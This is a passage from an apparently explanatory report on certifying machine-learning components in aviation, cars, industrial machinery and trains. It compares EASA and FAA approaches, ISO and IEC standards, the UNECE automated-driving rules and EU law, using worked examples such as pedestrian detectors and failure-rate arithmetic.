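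In its 2026 summary, EASA asks whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, rather than treating a human in the loop as sufficient protection. The Tempe crash illustrates the risk, since Uber's main safeguard was an operator who was not watching the road.

### What is binding in Europe?

Aircraft makers have to meet the ordinary airworthiness rules, but no general rule specific to learned components binds them yet. EASA describes Issue 2 of its concept paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. Its contents can still become binding on a particular project through special conditions, which are extra requirements EASA sets for one design when the existing rules don't cover a new feature. EASA wrote in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying its concept papers this way.

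| Document | Date | Coverage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Supervised and some unsupervised learning, Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | General specifications for trustworthy AI, Levels 1 and 2 | Proposed rule |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Draft guidance |

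EASA's notice of proposed amendment (NPA) responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, names Issue 2 as the basis. According to EASA's statements in Halldale, the proposal would initially limit criticality and prohibit safety-related systems from learning in service. Developers could still retrain a model on the ground and install it through a controlled change.

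Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA had planned to issue it in 2026, according to its announcement in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025), but had not done so by September.

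Proposed Issue 3 goes further than the proposed rule. According to EASA (2026), it covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA took comments on it until 12 August. Issue 3 also adds symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules. Symbolic AI needs its own form of assurance because the program can combine these facts and rules in ways that no engineer wrote down, even though they may be readable.

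*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two other ideas in the draft. The first is "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the human overseer, an arrangement that resembles a runtime monitor. The second is credit for "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, an EASA board could lower its required level by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

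The F-16's Auto GCAS shows the appeal of giving a system credit for its safety benefit. If authorities demand so much evidence that nobody installs a system like it, people could die in crashes it would have prevented. But an applicant must first prove the benefit, which takes good evidence of how often the system works and how often it intervenes when it shouldn't. The credit is therefore easier to justify for a system with a long trial record than for a new one.

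### A joint standard, still in draft

Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International has been working on ways to certify AI in aviation. Its planned standard has two names, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If the European and US aviation authorities both accept it, manufacturers could use one process for both, as they do with DO-178C for conventional software.

SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA based on the seventh draft of the standard, describes a first issue that covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems. This issue allows only supervised learning, and the model must not change in service. The standard defers reinforcement learning to a later issue and leaves human factors and information security to other work.

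The draft standard uses a W-shaped process like EASA's, with objectives for requirements, data, model design, validation, verification and implementation. Developers start with the usual safety assessment, and they have to meet more objectives when a failure could do more harm. If the assessment puts the component above level C, they can't use the standard.

Europe grades much of its air traffic software from 1 to 4, with 1 the strictest. The draft joint standard allows learned components up to grade 2, while Issue 2 of EASA's guidance stops at grade 3. An applicant could therefore follow the draft and still exceed EASA's limit.

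The presentation treats safety in machine learning as meeting set performance thresholds. This works only if the thresholds chosen in the safety assessment are the right ones. A detector that finds 99% of aircraft passes a 99% requirement, even if the 1% it misses are all gliders and the requirement should have covered gliders separately.

The committee has also struggled to finish the standard. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in mid-2027. EASA had worried that the standard would come too late to support its rulemaking, and the proposed rule did come out before it.

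### The FAA starts with individual projects

The FAA has written less general guidance than EASA and prefers to learn from actual applications. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* keeps existing methods where they work and adds new ones only where they clearly don't. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants to begin with less critical functions and gain experience in lower-risk operations, such as experimental aircraft and drones. They report that it also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and will start with learned AI. The UK's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), likewise recommends fixed models with a defined operational design domain for early uses.

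Where existing methods fall short, the FAA and the applicant agree on a means of compliance for that project and record it in a document called an issue paper. In a series of meetings with industry, the FAA has also described properties that applicants should state and measure for the finished model. They include:

- how closely its outputs match the right answers in the data
- what it does inside and outside its operational design domain
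- its expected error on new inputs, and the statistical confidence in that figure
- how much its output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The FAA has criticised the draft joint standard for concentrating on how developers make a model rather than on the model they install. The objection is sound, because a team can follow a good process and still produce a bad network. But an authority needs evidence about the process as well as the model, because test results depend on both. If developers choose a network using the same examples they later test it on, the measured error will look too low, and nobody can detect this from the finished model alone.

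### What has either authority approved?

The clearest precedent is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA approved as an issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards.

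That agreement settles what evidence Collins has to provide. It doesn't approve a finished product, although Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present the project as showing that certification is possible under existing processes. The function is also an easy case, because it is level D, where DO-178C doesn't require developers to account for a program's internals, and because a pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. This case therefore offers little guidance for a level C network, where the missing trace becomes a problem.

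In Europe, several manufacturers and suppliers have applied to certify AI functions, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 summary of its work on AI lists guidance, research and proposed rules but no approved airborne product. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of more ambitious systems at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050.

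## How do road-vehicle rules treat learned components?

The car industry has no single counterpart to DO-178C. Carmakers combine several voluntary standards, each aimed at a different source of harm, and must also comply with the law wherever they sell the car. For automated driving, the most important new law comes from the United Nations, where governments approved two matching sets of rules in June 2026.

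### Four standards and one missed child

Suppose the example car hits a child because its pedestrian detector missed the child. Which standard should have prevented this depends on why the detector missed them.

| Standard | Coverage | Possible cause of the collision |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A memory fault changed one of the detector's weights |
| ISO 21448 | Harm from a system that has no fault | The sun was low, and the detector can't cope with glare |
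| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI elements | The training images included too few crouching children |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole vehicle | The safety argument left out children, and nobody noticed |

In the usual 32-bit format, a memory fault that flips one bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably make the detector useless. ISO 26262 covers such faults as well as programming errors, and the amount of work it requires depends on the integrity level. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone (1 to 3), how often the situation arises (1 to 4) and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The standard sets the level using a table that is equivalent to adding the grades. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

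Failing to brake for pedestrians in a city scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 if nobody is at the wheel. If an attentive driver could prevent the collision in at least 90% of cases, the last grade drops to 2 and the level drops to C. Removing the driver therefore raises the detector's level even though the detector has not changed.

At ASIL D, its strictest safety level, ISO 26262 requires links between requirements, design and code, much as DO-178C does. It also highly recommends MC/DC, a measure of test coverage that a neural network can satisfy with a single image. The maker can split the ASIL D requirement between the detector and an independent emergency brake. But looking for faults won't help with glare, because a detector that fails in bright sun is still behaving as it was trained to.

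Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that turn a weakness of the system into a hazard. If a maker learns from road tests that its detector misses people in dark coats at dusk, it can retrain the detector or restrict the car to daylight. The maker also has to argue that few hazardous scenarios remain undiscovered, which is much harder to support than the claim that a known hazard has been fixed.

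### What replaces the trace to the code?

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 give developers little help with choosing training data or judging a trained model. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), fills this gap. ISO describes it as covering insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, so it extends both standards to learned components. It focuses on machine learning and describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

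That argument takes the place of the trace from requirement to code. For the pedestrian detector, it might run as follows:

- Vehicle requirement: the car stops for any person in its path.
- Detector requirement: in at most one encounter in a million, the detector misses a person within 30 metres for longer than 0.3 seconds.
- Data requirement: the training and test images include children, crouching people, rain and dusk, in stated proportions.
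- Evidence: test results for each of these groups, an analysis of the detector's mistakes, and records from cars in service.

A reviewer can follow this chain only as far as the data and the test results, and EASA's tracing stops at a similar point. The evidence is also statistical. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a component misses no more than one encounter in a million takes about 3 million independent encounters without a miss.

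Makers can rely less on the detector by adding redundancy, such as a second detector of a different design, or monitors that check the outputs or recognise unfamiliar inputs. ISO/PAS 8800 treats such changes to the surrounding architecture as part of development. These are the forms of runtime assurance described earlier, and a second detector still does not help if the same spray makes both fail.

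ISO/PAS 8800 has less authority than the other two ISO documents. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses to publish guidance before there is agreement on a full standard, and ISO already lists it for revision. The example car's detector is a deep neural network, but ISO says the specification doesn't go into the details of particular methods like this one.

UL 4600, a US standard whose drafting Philip Koopman led, covers the safety case for a complete autonomous vehicle. It gives long lists of topics that the safety case must address, and the maker must justify leaving one out. It prescribes no particular technology or pass mark. An independent assessor checks the argument. The maker must also choose measurements that would reveal a false claim once the cars are in service. For example, suppose the maker claims one long miss per million encounters with pedestrians. If the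 fleet records three in its first 100,000 encounters, the claim is almost certainly wrong, even if the test results supported it.

### A competent and careful driver

The UN rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle's design before the vehicle is sold. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 has matching technical requirements and is open to countries with other systems, including the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. Both apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain, even if a person sometimes has to take over. They don't cover ordinary driver assistance.

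Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) gives the draft's central principle, which is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver".

UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping, puts numbers on part of that phrase. It includes a model driver for situations such as another car cutting in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of 0.774 g. At 40 km/h, this driver needs about 24 metres to stop. By this standard, an automated car should avoid a stationary obstacle that appears 30 metres ahead, but it could hit one that appears 15 metres ahead without doing worse than the model driver.

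The model describes a competent driver better than a careful one. When a ball rolls into the street, a careful driver slows down in case a child follows, while the model driver brakes only for something already in the way. A car could therefore match the model's reactions and still drive less carefully than a good human driver.

### The evidence a maker has to provide

The maker needs a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling changes and learning from incidents. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that this system must cover the whole life cycle and undergo an audit.

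The maker also has to test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. To test how the car responds to a child stepping out from behind a parked van, a simulator could combine ten car speeds, ten child speeds, ten van positions and ten light levels, for 10,000 runs. A track team could repeat 30 of them with a dummy. If the real car stops two metres from the dummy where the simulated car stopped six metres away, the other 9,970 results are in doubt too. The rules therefore include criteria for the credibility of test environments. Road tests add situations that the simulation and track teams didn't think of, though rarely the most dangerous ones.

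All this evidence goes into a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft GTR's "center of gravity". According to Sidley, authorities evaluate whether the tests and evidence are suitable and can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. The reviewer is a type-approval authority under the UN Regulation and may be a designated assessor in countries that use the GTR, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by lawyers at Covington.

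After launch, the maker must monitor the vehicles and report significant safety events. The vehicles must also have a system that stores safety-relevant data. Crashes are rare, so regulators are looking for earlier warning signs. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by the rule-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, tested such signs on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A short gap is a useful sign of risky driving, but it may not reveal a detector that misses pedestrians, because the car can still keep a safe distance from other vehicles.

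This approach leaves a lot to judgement. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained when presenting the drafts in March 2026 that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. By October, the UK had found that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. Two authorities could read such gaps differently and reach opposite decisions about the same car.

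A guidance document is meant to make their decisions more consistent. WP.29 received a version dated 13 November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Approved in June, but not yet binding

WP.29 approved both texts on 24 June 2026, but they have different legal effects. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) lists the 12 parties that voted for the GTR, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The vote established the GTR immediately, but the GTR doesn't bind a carmaker until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each party should start a process to adopt all or part of the text, and must notify WP.29 if it finds it can't.

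Regulation 185 can bind carmakers more directly, because countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) still called it a draft in a formal notice dated 30 July and gave countries six months to object. It counts as adopted and enters into force unless more than a fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027. A country that objects isn't bound by it, even if it enters into force. UN News reported that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, but that timeline doesn't apply to Regulation 185.

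The European Union already has binding type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. These rules also rely on a management system, traffic scenarios and reports from vehicles in use. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721, on the same day as the UN notice. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. In January, a Chinese delegate had said that the planned national rules were based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions.

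### Do the rules reach inside the software?

NHTSA's outline of the draft GTR has six headings: general requirements for driving, interactions with users, the maker's management system, the test environment, the safety case, and monitoring after release. None covers how the driving software works internally. A maker may use separate modules, a single end-to-end model or something in between, as long as the evidence is convincing.

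The internal design still matters to the safety case, because the maker has to explain how it has dealt with each hazard. A maker that puts a checked emergency brake behind its learned planner can include a proof about the brake, while a maker with only an end-to-end model has to rely on tests, mileage and its development process. An authority could find the case for the end-to-end model weaker and ask for more tests, although the outline does not ban the design.

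Approval authorities have little guidance on AI itself. According to UNECE's *AI* (2025), the UK and Germany proposed a working group on AI because carmakers were presenting vehicles in which it performed safety-critical functions, and approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how it was developed. In March 2026, when the new rules were nearly finished, Sweden's delegate was still asking for clarification of how authorities should assess AI. CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025), a December 2025 submission by the suppliers' and carmakers' associations, also sought to clarify a statement on the use of AI in connection with the draft GTR.

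Access to a system's internals is a separate problem. In October 2026 the UK and its approval authority considered whether a supplier could get an automated driving system approved separately from the car, as lamp and tyre makers already do with their products. One audit could then cover several car models, but they warned that information might be withheld and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The supplier could keep the system's internals secret, making it a black box to the carmaker that installs it.

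### Japan's questions about end-to-end systems

Japan addressed system structure directly in a paper dated 2 October 2026. It accepts that end-to-end systems can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. Its concerns are limited visibility into how the system makes decisions, poor reproducibility, and the difficulty of finding the root cause of an accident. The paper contains no finished requirements. Japan proposes to identify the issues first, then discuss possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and only then amend the rules.

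Poor reproducibility looks like the easiest of these concerns to address. A fixed network on fixed hardware normally gives the same output for the same input, so investigators can replay a crash if they have the exact model and all of its sensor data. Ten 8-megapixel cameras taking 30 pictures a second produce about 2.4 gigabytes a second at one byte per pixel. The last 30 seconds before a crash would take up about 72 gigabytes, less than an ordinary phone can hold. A rule could require makers to keep these data and an archived copy of every model version they release.

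A replay can show the car driving at the child again, but it doesn't explain why. Investigators can change the replay, for instance by removing the parked van or brightening the child's coat, and see when the car stops. This can identify which conditions affect the car's behavior, even if no one understands the network. It takes longer than looking up a label such as "bicycle" in a log, which investigators of the Tempe crash could do, and it may not reveal whether other situations would cause the same failure.

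### The Dutch alternative

Three weeks later, the Netherlands proposed to regulate AI through the companies that make it. Under its plan, each maker would run an AI management system alongside its existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The new system would cover data, model development, verification and validation, control of changes, and monitoring in operation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, this would avoid test procedures for AI in specific products and new approvals when a maker updates a model.

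The proposal has practical advantages. Makers may retrain their models many times a year, and an authority that repeated every test each time would either delay improvements or stop looking closely. Rules about process also don't become obsolete when the technology changes.

But a well-run company can still train a bad model, and the FAA raised a similar objection to aviation's draft joint standard. The objection is stronger for updates. An audit of the company's procedures might make an assessor 99% certain that an update has made the car no worse, but Zhao and colleagues calculate that the car would still need to drive another 19 million miles without a death.

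The Dutch idea is also hard to reconcile with WP.29's own advice. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that software updates should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. The two positions are compatible only if somebody can tell which updates are significant. A reviewer can see whether the threshold in the hand-written emergency brake has changed, but the maker would have to compare the old and new versions of a retrained detector on a large set of tests, which amounts to a product-specific AI test.

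### A risk catalogue and a deadline

The Dutch paper went to the UN's informal working group on AI, which WP.29 set up in 2025 after the British and German proposal. The group's first task was to review existing standards, research and practice, and to write guidance.

By April 2026 it had a catalogue of 23 risks across five stages: specification, model design and training, data, verification and validation, and use on the road. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the risks include black-box behaviour, data poisoning, insufficient test coverage and changes in conditions after training. The catalogue links each risk to standards that may help to manage it, such as ISO/PAS 8800. OICA and CLEPA proposed their own text, which lists 14 risks. The UK wanted to add six risks that concern companies more than models, including too little independence between the people who develop a system and those who verify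 it.

The counts are a poor guide to how strict the result will be, since one broad risk can cover several narrow ones. The document's legal force matters more, and several participants want to limit it. The drafters' instructions are to use conceptual language and avoid prescriptive guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The American carmakers' association AAPC argued that the text should support later decisions on regulation without pre-empting them. The EU had insisted from the start that the group's work should not limit what governments do next.

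UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, which went to WP.29 in June 2026, lists insufficient documentation and traceability among seven risks that affect the whole system. Listing missing traceability as a risk does not make traceability a requirement. A maker could respond by keeping better records of its data and model versions, but the model's weights would still not correspond to any requirement.

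According to GlobalAutoRegs, WP.29 extended the group's mandate by a year, and the formal document is due for WP.29's June 2027 session. Binding changes would have to come through the separate group that maintains Regulation 185 and the GTR, which has end-to-end systems on the agenda for its meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists a target of finishing intermediate drafts of that group's amendments by January 2028, and a deadline of January 2029 for the final drafts. Manufacturers may therefore get end-to-end cars approved well before any rule specifically addresses such designs.

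### Should regulators judge only behaviour?

A car harms people through what it does, however its software works internally. Countries license human drivers on this basis, testing how they drive without examining how their brains work. The AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles in North America, supported the draft GTR's preference for performance requirements over prescriptive ones.

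Rules about structure can also lock in the wrong design. If regulators had required separate modules in 2018, the rule might have kept Waymo's current system off the road, despite its low crash rate. Uber's test car had readable labels and a separate planning stage, but it still killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

Judging a car only by its behaviour is a weak test because the authority sees so little of that behaviour before approval. A car that fails in one out of every 1,000 dangerous situations still has a 37% chance of passing every test if the authority chooses 1,000 such situations at random. A fixed list of tests is worse, because a maker can tune the car to the list. The comparison with human drivers is also imperfect. People see in much the same way, so an examiner can assume that a candidate who stops for an adult will also stop for a crouching child, but nobody can assume this about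 a detector.

The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, recommends in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) changing and randomising test scenarios so that makers can't design for a known set. It also wants AI systems to be able to explain how specific inputs led to specific decisions, so that identified risks don't recur. This would require explaining the system's internal workings, which current methods can't reliably do for a large network. A maker could satisfy an inspector with a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the network did.

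Regulators could instead require a structure that they can check, such as the external guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The maker could then use any driving model, and the authority could test the guard separately and inspect its code. This would also reduce Japan's concern about accident investigations, because the record would show whether the guard had detected an obstacle and how it responded. Such a rule would work best for solid obstacles and help much less with a car that runs a red light.

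## How do general safety standards and other industries grade learned components?

The safety standards for trains, chemical plants and factory machines are largely based on IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. ISO 26262 is its adaptation for cars. A typical safety function closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers work out how much the function must reduce the risk, then give it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

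*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) points out that this analysis treats every control system as a black box. The level depends on the harm a failure would cause, so a neural network and a simple relay that do the same job get the same level. For functions that work continuously or act more than once a year, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures.

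| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it | AI-based fault correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | No recommendation either way |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | Not recommended |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | Not recommended |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 100 million | 300 million | Not recommended |

The hours come from the rule of three, at 95% confidence. Braband and Schäbe also give 300 million hours for SIL 4, but ask for a stricter 3 million hours for SIL 1. They say such totals are hard to reach in practice.

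Functions that act less than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, are instead limited in how often they may fail when needed. A SIL 2 shutdown has to work in more than 99 of 100 emergencies. About 300 realistic tests without a failure would demonstrate that, while SIL 4 would take 30,000. Testing can therefore provide much more of the safety evidence for a rarely used shutdown than for a detector that works all day.

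### Does IEC 61508 ban AI?

Experts disagree about the table's last column. In the university course text *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, Lundteigen concludes that the standard's current edition, from 2010, does not permit AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) also treats the entry as advice against AI in general, and finds the same caution in standards for railway software, machinery and nuclear plants. It also lists aviation's DO-178C as banning AI, which is an overstatement because the FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network.

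Braband and Schäbe, who work for the train maker Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, read the entry more narrowly. They argue that it concerns AI that reacts to a fault in the control system, such as a program that estimates pressure from other readings when a pressure sensor fails. This kind of fault correction could make the system unpredictable when something has already gone wrong. Under this reading, the entry doesn't apply to a pedestrian detector, because it is an ordinary feature of the system.

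The narrow reading fits the text better. IEC 61508's explanation of the entry describes AI with rules that engineers can derive from the specifications and check against them, which sounds like the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban. According to Lundteigen, it means the standard strongly advises against a technique, and anyone who uses it has to justify the choice.

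This helps the detector little, because it still has to meet the rest of the standard. IEC 61508 lists dozens of other techniques, including coding rules, code analysis and requirements tracing. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), reviews these techniques one by one. Most work for the software libraries that run a network, but several are very difficult to apply to the trained model, and tracing again raises the problem of specifying every kind of pedestrian.

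Braband and Schäbe suggest treating a learned model's errors like random hardware failures and giving them part of the permitted failure rate. For example, a warehouse robot might have a SIL 2 function that stops it for people, with a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours. If its sensors, computer and brakes use up 40% of that limit, the model that detects people may cause at most 0.6 dangerous failures per million hours. If the robot meets ten people an hour, the model can miss at most about one in 17 million.

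This gives the detector a clear target, but showing that it meets the target takes about 50 million independent encounters without a miss. The errors also have to occur unpredictably, like the failure of a worn relay, but a detector that can't recognise a kneeling person fails every time someone kneels.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) rejects linking levels to lists of techniques for machine learning. Developers would instead argue that the measures they chose for each system are sufficient. UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 take a similar approach for cars.

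### A grid of classes and uses

TR 5469 grades AI on two scales. The first is the technology class, which depends on how far existing safety standards can deal with the AI:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it using existing standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that supply the missing safety properties.
- Class III: nobody knows suitable methods.

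The second scale is the usage level. The last column applies it to the example car.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in a safety-related system and can make automatic decisions | The pedestrian detector |
| A2 | Works in a safety-related system but makes no automatic decisions | A network that reports a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can make automatic decisions | An AI agent that writes the emergency brake's code |
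| B2 | Helps to develop a function that makes no automatic decisions | An AI agent that writes the code for the lens report |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned planner behind an independent emergency brake |
| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it | A voice assistant on a separate virtual computer |

Existing standards are enough for class I at any level and for any class at level D. Class II needs extra requirements at levels A to C, and no accepted approach exists for class III at those levels. Only AI at level D may keep learning in service.

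The hand-written emergency brake is conventional software, so it does not need to be classified in the grid. The learned decision tree with 32 endings could be class I at level A1, because TR 5469 allows this when people analyse and verify a model after training. But TR 5469 warns that decision trees in real applications soon become too complex to understand. The average of 500 deep trees would hardly qualify.

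The pedestrian detector is class II at level A1. TR 5469 gives the same grade to a similar network that processes a car's camera images. TR 5469 does not grade a planner, but its example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. A learned planner fits this description if the emergency brake can stop the car when the planner makes a dangerous mistake. A brake that reacts only to obstacles can't keep the planner from running red lights, so for that hazard the planner belongs at A1.

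An end-to-end system without an independent guard would also be at A1, and its maker would have to show that it is class II rather than class III. The boundary between those classes is vague. TR 5469 puts the camera network in class II because engineers can name methods for properties such as robustness and generalisation. For labelling, it suggests that two people mark each image independently and a third person marks a random 10%. This would catch careless labels but would not reveal that the data set has no images of wheelchair users. A class II grade therefore gives no assurance that the available methods are enough.

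The grid also leaves out how much harm a failure could do, which the SIL covers. TR 5469's second example is a network that helps a warehouse robot decide when to stop. It is at level A1, the same as the car's camera network, even though a slow robot may be far less dangerous.

In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) objects that TR 5469 describes AI as a store of knowledge that ordinary software consults for predictions. That description doesn't fit a modified F-15 that NASA flew, whose neural network adjusted the flight controls directly and kept adapting in the air. The published text of TR 5469 words the passage differently from Ladkin's quotation, which weakens the objection. The F-15 still has no place in the grid, because its network affected safety and learned during flight.

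### From description to requirements

TR 5469 contains no requirements, so nobody can comply with or violate it. Ladkin notes that courts may still treat such a document as evidence of good professional practice.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional functions that guard an AI system, and for AI used in development. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists Part 3 as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Like ISO/PAS 8800, TS 22440 will rank below a full international standard even when finished.

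IEC 61508 is also being revised, and the final vote on its third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains current. The new edition clarifies how AI fits into the standard's scope but leaves most of the detail to other documents.

A 2025 draft of Part 1, described in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers class I software directly and class II software only in combination with a new specification, TS 22440. Under that wording, the pedestrian detector would for the first time have a way to comply with IEC 61508, but only with TS 22440. BSI's draft of Part 3 also mentions class III software but doesn't explain how it could comply.

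### How EU law sorts the same detector

In the European Union, the law that applies to a detector depends on the product it goes into. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that certain EU laws cover and require a third party to assess. Safety components include parts whose failure would endanger people, even if their purpose isn't safety. A learned planner can therefore count as a safety component, although TR 5469 might put it outside the safety function.

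The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data, keep records, allow human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. These duties don't apply directly to AI in aircraft, cars or trains, but the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes new rules under each industry's laws. EASA's proposed rules for aviation are one result.

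The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. One reason for the delay was to give companies time to obtain the necessary standards, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

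The warehouse robot comes under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The Regulation requires a third party to assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", whereas makers can declare compliance themselves for many other machine parts. It also forbids machines from changing their own settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation.

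It is unclear whether a network that stays fixed after training counts as "self-evolving". The everyday meaning suggests a component that keeps changing in service, but the Regulation's reasons for the stricter assessment include such systems' opacity and dependence on data, which also apply to a fixed network. The answer may make little difference for the robot's detector, because devices that protect people by detecting their presence already need a third-party assessment unless the maker follows a harmonised standard that covers all the relevant requirements. Such a standard is unlikely to exist for a learned detector.

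Because of the amendment to the AI Act, a robot maker can't rely on the 2024 text alone. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) lists machinery as a special case and describes a new way to relieve particular sectors of duties.

### Trains: a detector beside the signalling

A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1,400 metres to stop. Drivers often can't see that far, so railways keep trains apart with signalling, which reserves a section of track for each train. A train protection system calculates how fast the train may go and applies the brakes if the train exceeds that speed. Engineers can write these rules down and trace them to code, much like the rule for the example car's emergency brake.

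Train protection can't detect a person or a fallen tree on the track. A learned obstacle detector can run beside it and request braking, but can't raise the speed limit or extend the reserved track. If the detector misses a tree, the train is no less safe than it would be without the detector, as long as the driver keeps watching the track. Under TR 5469, the detector could be level C, which includes AI that reduces risk further and whose failure isn't critical.

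The same detection network moves from level C to A1 when the train has no driver, because it then has to monitor the track in the driver's place. Germany's safe.trAIn project, led by Siemens, worked on how to make the safety case for this kind of detection on driverless regional trains.

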